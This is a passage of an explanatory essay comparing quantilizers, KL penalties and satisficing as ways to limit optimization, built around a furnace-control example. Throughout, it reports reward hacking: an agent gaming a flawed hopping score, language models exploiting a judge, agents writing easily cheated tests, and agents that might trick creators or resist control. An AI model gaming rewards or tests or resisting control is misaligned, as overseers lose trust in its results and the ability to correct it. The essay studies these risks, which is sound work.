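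Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

so the expected harm is at most ten times what people cause. The engineers don't need to know what *c* is. On the furnace, the crews exceed 500 °C on 0.135 per cent of days and the quantilizer on 1.35 per cent. The risk rises by the full factor of ten because all the crews' hottest days are in the top tenth. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit the expected harm in this way.

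| Part of the crews' settings used | Lowest setting | Average setting | Days above 500 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 485.0 °C | 489.0 °C | 0.27% |
| Best tenth | 491.4 °C | 493.8 °C | 1.35% |
| Best hundredth | 496.6 °C | 498.3 °C | 13.5% |
| Best thousandth | 500.5 °C | 501.8 °C | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting the fraction seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table, each step adds less than five degrees, but the last one takes the furnace over the limit every day.

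On this simple furnace, an engineer who can estimate the risks does better with a back-off. The quantilizer is more useful when the engineers have overlooked a danger. Suppose the program could save money by cutting the cooling air to the furnace's shell. The crews avoid this because an old weld would crack, but nobody wrote that down. An exact optimizer would cut the air on its first day. If the crews have cut it by mistake on one day in 10,000, the quantilizer will cut it on at most one day in 1,000.

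The same property means that the quantilizer inherits human errors. If the crews skip a tedious inspection on 5 per cent of days, and skipping it always puts the day's profit in the top tenth, the quantilizer will skip it half the time. The bound also gives little protection when people already run a substantial risk. If the lining really fails at 492 °C, the crews run too hot on 8 per cent of days, and the quantilizer does so on 81 per cent.

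According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, where the same choice comes up many times. Suppose the furnace lining cracks after ten days in a row above 491.4 °C. If temperatures under the crews vary independently from day to day, any given ten-day stretch has a one in ten billion chance of being that hot. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth every morning produces such a stretch in its first ten days. The bound is still tenfold for each day's choice, but it grows to a factor of ten billion over the whole stretch.

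The program could instead pick from the top tenth of the crews' complete ten-day schedules. The tenfold bound would then cover the whole ten days, but the average temperature would be only 487.8 °C, because hot and cool days largely cancel out within a schedule. With year-long schedules, the average would be about 485.5 °C, hardly better than the crews. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization. The computation is therefore manageable, but the guarantee still reduces profit.

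Quantilizing offers an answer to Armstrong. Building a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will almost never do so either.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated games with a flawed score. In one, the aim was to hop forward, but the score rewarded only leaning forward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. It also gamed the score in the other two games, and the quantilizers did better than it in all three. A quantilizer that used the best hundredth of the demonstrations hopped clearly better than a program that imitated the human players, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

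Taylor's guarantee did not apply to the hopping game, where the method worked best. The guarantee requires a limit on how far an outcome's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, a few excellent actions can offset some terrible ones in the human average, and the quantilizer may pick only the terrible ones. Carey adds that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of human behaviour and copies it imperfectly, so it may fall short of the guarantee even where the theory applies.

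### Charging for unfamiliar behaviour

A designer can also let the program depart from human behaviour but charge it for doing so. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler* or *KL divergence*. It is zero if the program behaves exactly like the people and grows as the program puts more weight on things they rarely do. For two bell curves with the crews' standard deviation of 5 °C and averages *m* and 485, the divergence is (*m* − 485)²/50. With a charge of β per unit of divergence, the furnace program maximizes

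(*m* − 485) − β(*m* − 485)²/50

The gain from each degree stays the same while the charge for it rises, so the best average is 25/β degrees above the crews' 485. (Allowing other shapes of distribution doesn't help, because with this reward the best one is the crews' own curve, shifted.)

With β = 5, the average is 490 °C and the furnace exceeds 500 °C on 2.3 per cent of days. With β = 1, the average is 510 °C and the furnace exceeds the limit on 98 per cent of days. The right β therefore depends on how the reward compares with the danger, which the engineers don't know.

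At β = 5, the program runs almost four degrees cooler on average than the tenth-quantilizer but exceeds the limit more often. The quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the crews. The penalty limits only the total departure from the crews' behavior, so an action's probability increases by a larger factor when its reward is higher. With the penalty, a day at 500 °C becomes 12 times as likely as under the crews, and a day at 505 °C becomes 33 times as likely.

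Developers use the same penalty when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the language model before this stage of training. Developers include the penalty because a model that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit errors in it.

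Several recent papers question how much protection this gives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. On the furnace, raising the average by five degrees incurs the same penalty as lowering it by five, so only the reward determines the direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but the program is still optimizing that reward.

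*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no visible benefit from penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on scores from a judge model, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and had a stronger judge mark the results. The trained models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar degree at every weight. The paper notes that this agrees with earlier work by Gao and colleagues. The researchers tested the penalty with only one model and one training judge. A heavier penalty might have worked, because a heavy enough one keeps a model almost where it started and gives it little chance to exploit anything.

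*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) is more favourable. It says the penalty can significantly reduce such exploitation, but also restricts what the model can learn and can make the final result worse. The paper promotes a more flexible replacement, which is a reason to emphasize these drawbacks.

Some developers have stopped using the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent models trained without it, and the *Wasserstein* paper cites an argument that there is no need to suppress large changes that improve a model's reasoning. This margin is as easy to remove as a back-off, since a developer only has to set β to zero.

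*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a subtler weakness. Developers usually can't measure how far a program departs from real human behaviour, so they measure how far it departs from a model trained to imitate people. Such a model is uncertain about unfamiliar situations and gives some probability to actions that people would never take. Suppose the imitator gives a 1 per cent chance to a shortcut that the crews would always refuse. With β = 5, a program would take the shortcut on about half of all days if it earned 23 units a day more by doing so, and on about 80 per cent of days if it earned 30 units more. A penalty based on the crews' true behaviour would have ruled the shortcut out.

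The paper describes the usual principle as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and proposes a stricter one, "Don't do anything I might never do". This needs a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a high probability only if it is confident that a person might take it, and asks for help when it is unsure. In theory, with a cautious enough setting, the penalty restricts the program at least as strongly as a penalty based on the real person would. In an extreme case, though, the imitator might rule out every action, so the program would depend on people indefinitely.

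### Programs that learn with a target

Some researchers build satisficing into the learning process. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, and Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a program that repeatedly chooses among several actions whose rewards it doesn't know in advance. It gives each action the value

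(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and picks the action with the highest value. When some action meets the aspiration level, the formula favours acceptable actions that the program has already tried often. When none does, it favours actions that the program has rarely tried, because a small share of trials shrinks the shortfall.

Ito and colleagues estimated these quantities with a neural network and tested the program on an artificial dataset and on sensor readings from a space shuttle. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time. Averaged across 100 simulations of 10,000 choices each, their program had lower regret than the standard methods they compared it with.

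This result provides little information about margins, because low regret means the program came close to the maximum. Shinriki and colleagues define the "optimal" aspiration level as halfway between the best and second-best expected rewards. At that level only the best action is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing choose the same action. The aspiration level in this work is a way to search efficiently, and would leave a margin only if somebody set it lower.

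Shinriki and colleagues also found that the program never settles on one setting if the aspiration level is out of reach. Suppose three furnace settings earn 5, 10 and 15 units, and the aspiration level is 20. Each time the program tries a setting, that setting's share of trials grows and its value falls, so the program moves on to another. The three values end up roughly equal, with the settings getting about 18, 27 and 55 per cent of the trials. If the third setting were unsafe, the program would use it more than half the time. In simulations, letting the program adjust its aspiration level from the evidence reduced its regret. In a hazardous plant, however, the target and any margin it left would then depend on the earnings the program had found achievable.

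The aspiration level can also apply to several goals at once. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximizes one quality of a language model's answers while keeping the others above set thresholds. It beat standard methods in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Each threshold is a minimum, so if the other qualities compete with the maximized one, the method will tend to push them down to their thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this kind of satisficing reduces over-optimization of flawed rewards.

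Jobst Heitzig and colleagues go further in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*. In the simplest version of their design, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is as bad as falling short. With a target of 490 °C, the furnace agent can no longer treat 485 and 500 as equally good, and it has no reason to run hotter if its control improves or the limit is raised.

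A target for the average still allows many different plans. The agent could hold the furnace at 490 °C every day or alternate between 470 and 510 °C. The engineers would need another criterion, such as the least daily variation, to choose between these plans. They would also have to pick the target, and picking 490 rather than 495 takes much the same knowledge as calculating a back-off.

### The dispute over cost

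Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the drawbacks of satisficers and quantilizers to outweigh their benefits. The paper accepts their premise that finding a way to exploit a reward takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. But it says that limiting optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where there is no danger.

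In the furnace example, an exact optimizer at a stated limit of 500 °C earns 15 units a day more than the crews. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth each day keeps 8.8 of those 15 units, but one that picks from year-long schedules keeps only about half a unit. So DeepMind's objection is strongest when the guarantee has to cover a long series of decisions, as it would for an agent that runs a plant by itself.

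Adam Jermyn reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). A model that quantilizes by sampling has to generate about ten answers to get one from its top tenth, and about a hundred to get one from its top hundredth. Jermyn thought developers would probably get more from the same computing power by training a bigger model for longer.

DeepMind's paper favors limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize. For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. If training rewards both steps together, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. The alternative is to reward the tests separately, based on whether an overseer approves of them. The overseer doesn't have to notice the possible cheat, because easy tests don't look very useful. The paper cites experiments in which this approach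 prevented such multi-step exploits.

A shorter horizon would not restore the furnace's safety margin, because a hotter furnace earns more on the same day. Training the program on an overseer's approval might restore it. An experienced operator who reviews the program's plans can object to 500 °C without being able to explain why, and the program would then learn some of the caution that nobody managed to list. But if the operator approves whichever plan earns the most, the margin will still be lost.

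The argument for limiting optimization is that full optimization leaves no room for mistakes in the goal. *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a 2022 post, argues that a precise goal picks out a single best state of the world, which is unlikely to be one that people would want. An agent that accepts many outcomes might accept some good ones, and would have no incentive to trick its creators. A commenter replied that it would have no incentive to avoid tricking them either. For example, an agent that gives every possible world a score of 3 is indifferent to everything, so what it does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This is a good objection to satisficers but a weaker one to quantilizers, which break ties by copying people.

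Maier and colleagues also favour a limit, because they expect strong optimization of a general-purpose AI to produce agents that resist control. They think a limit contains this risk. If they are right, the harm prevented could outweigh the lost performance.

Neither side has measured both the loss and the benefit on a realistic task, and DeepMind's paper says that most of the methods it discusses in this area remain untested in frontier systems. The calculation is easier for a single plant. The daily quantilizer gives up 6.2 units a day compared with running at 500 °C, or about 2,300 a year. If wrecking the furnace loses 23,000 units, the quantilizer breaks even when it lowers the annual chance of a wreck by ten percentage points.

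The engineers can also use the quantilizer's ranking without letting it control anything. They can sort the crews' past days by profit, take the best tenth, and ask the operators what happened on each one. Some of those days will have been profitable because of luck or skill. On others, somebody may have skipped an inspection or had a scare that nobody logged, and the engineers can add a limit to the program to guard against that danger.
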